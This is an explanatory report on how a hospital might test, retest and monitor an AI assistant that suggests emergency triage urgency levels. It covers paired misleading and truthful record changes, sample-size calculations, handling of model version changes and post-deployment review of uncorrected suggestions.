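An emergency department might use an AI assistant that combines a nurse's triage note with the referral letter and the patient's record. The assistant then searches the hospital's protocols and suggests one of five levels of urgency.

The testers would start with the department's incident reports, looking for patients whose care suffered because information was wrong or missing. These reports show how much harm such problems can do, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed. The testers should also read a random sample of ordinary records and count the missing measurements, copied mistakes and contradictions to see how common each problem is.

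They would then turn each common or dangerous problem into a pair of changes, one that is misleading or leaves something out and one that is truthful and should affect the answer.

| Problem in the records | Misleading or incomplete version | Right response | Truthful version | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative's opinion | Chest pain; her husband says it is only stress | Keep the same urgency | Her husband says she fainted on the way | Raise the urgency |
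| Missing measurement | Breathless patient with no oxygen level recorded | Ask for it, and do not assume it is normal | Oxygen level is 84% | Raise the urgency |
| Conflicting medicine lists | Head injury; the letter lists no blood thinner, but the pharmacy record does | Point out the conflict and allow for the drug until someone checks | Patient and pharmacy agree that she stopped it a year ago | Do not raise the urgency because of the drug |
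| Outdated protocol | The search returns the old sepsis protocol alongside the current one | Follow the current one | The hospital issues a new protocol with a lower threshold | Follow the new one |

Clinicians who did not build the system should agree on the right responses before anyone runs it. The system passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a system that ignored all relatives would fail the first row.

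The test should use the whole product, with the same instructions, search software and record connections that nurses will use. For the outdated protocol, testers should put the old document in the searchable collection instead of pasting it into the prompt. This shows whether the search finds it and whether the model then follows it. A final round with nurses would show how often they correct a bad suggestion.

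### How many cases are enough?

The hospital should set limits according to the harm an error could cause. The limits below are examples, and each applies to cases that the assistant handles correctly in the clean version.

| Error after a misleading change | Highest acceptable rate | Cases needed if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| A patient who needs immediate care is told to wait | 1% | 299 |
| A lower-risk patient waits somewhat too long | 5% | 59 |
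| A patient gets more urgent care than necessary | 10% | 29 |

To see whether 1% is strict enough, suppose 1,600 patients a year need immediate care and 5% of their records contain a false reassurance. That is 80 patients a year, so a 1% failure rate would delay care for one of them about every 15 months.

The last column comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

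(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 cases with no failures, the upper limit p is 0.99%, so the system could still fail about 1% of the time. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit. If the system fails one of the 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need 473 cases with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%.

Running 30 cases ten times each gives 300 results, but much less evidence than running 300 different cases once. Suppose the assistant always fails with one type of patient, such as people who take a particular drug, and 5% of patients are of this type. The chance that a random set of 30 cases includes none of them is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, and repeating the same cases doesn't change that. With 300 different cases, the chance is about one in five million.

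If each case always passes or always fails, 300 passes from repeated runs of 30 cases rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. The limit would be lower if failures were partly random, but a test with no failures gives no information about how random they are. It is therefore safest to count the 300 passes as 30 pieces of evidence. Three hundred cases written from 30 templates, with only the names and ages changed, have much the same problem.

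Repeat runs still help find occasional failures. If a case fails in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the failure.

The limit also needs to hold for each kind of disturbance. If 300 cases are split evenly among six kinds, a perfect score on the 50 cases of one kind is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% for that kind. Testers can apply several disturbances to the same 300 patients wherever they fit, which is cheaper than finding 1,800 patients. Each kind then has up to 300 independent cases, and most of the extra expense is clinicians' time to check the altered versions.

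Small hospitals may struggle to find enough serious cases. If 2% of patients need immediate care, a hospital needs about 15,000 past visits to find 300 such cases. Ten hospitals could contribute 30 cases each, but the combined result would be an average and could hide a problem at one of them. Public examples of local testing would also help, but Amoei and colleagues knew of none for the overlap audit they propose.

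### Retesting after changes

A passing result applies only to the version the hospital tested. The assistant can change when the supplier replaces the model, someone edits the assistant's instructions, or the hospital adds a protocol to the searchable collection. The supplier may not announce every change, and an unannounced change is one possible reason Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such different results in Nadkarni and Omar's two runs.

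The contract should therefore lock the model version where possible and require notice before any change. The hospital would repeat the full test after a new model or a major change to the instructions, and run a smaller, fixed set of cases every week to catch unannounced changes. A set of 60 cases would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure if a change raised the failure rate to 5%, but only a 45% chance if the rate rose to 1%, so the small set cannot replace the full test.

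Testers should keep some cases private so that developers can't tune the product to them, and should regularly add new cases from recent incidents.

In the US, a device maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that sets out future changes, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains. Once the FDA has cleared or approved the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan suits planned improvements better than a switch to a new general-purpose model, whose behaviour is hard to predict. In the EU, such a switch might count as a significant design change and bring an older system under the AI Act.

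### Monitoring in daily use

For each patient, the hospital should record what the assistant received, which documents it retrieved, which version was running, what it suggested and what the nurse decided. When a nurse corrects a suggestion, a short note of the reason helps show whether the system was misled or the nurse had a different opinion. A near miss, where someone catches a dangerous suggestion in time, should lead to a new pair of test cases.

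The number of corrections is a poor measure of safety on its own. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and attentive nurses correct 20 of them and follow the other 10. If the nurses come to trust the assistant and correct only 5, the number of wrong suggestions that affect patients rises from 10 to 25, even though the drop in logged corrections looks like an improvement.

To detect this, clinicians need to review suggestions that nobody corrected. A random sample of 100 would contain only about one of the 10 wrong suggestions in the first situation, so clinicians should also review patients whose cases are more likely to involve errors, such as those whom the assistant rated as low urgency but who needed intensive care within a day, or who returned soon after going home. They still need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the selected patients are not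 typical.

The hospital should decide in advance what will make it suspend the assistant, and should practise working without it. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a written plan for monitoring them after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for emergency triage take effect.
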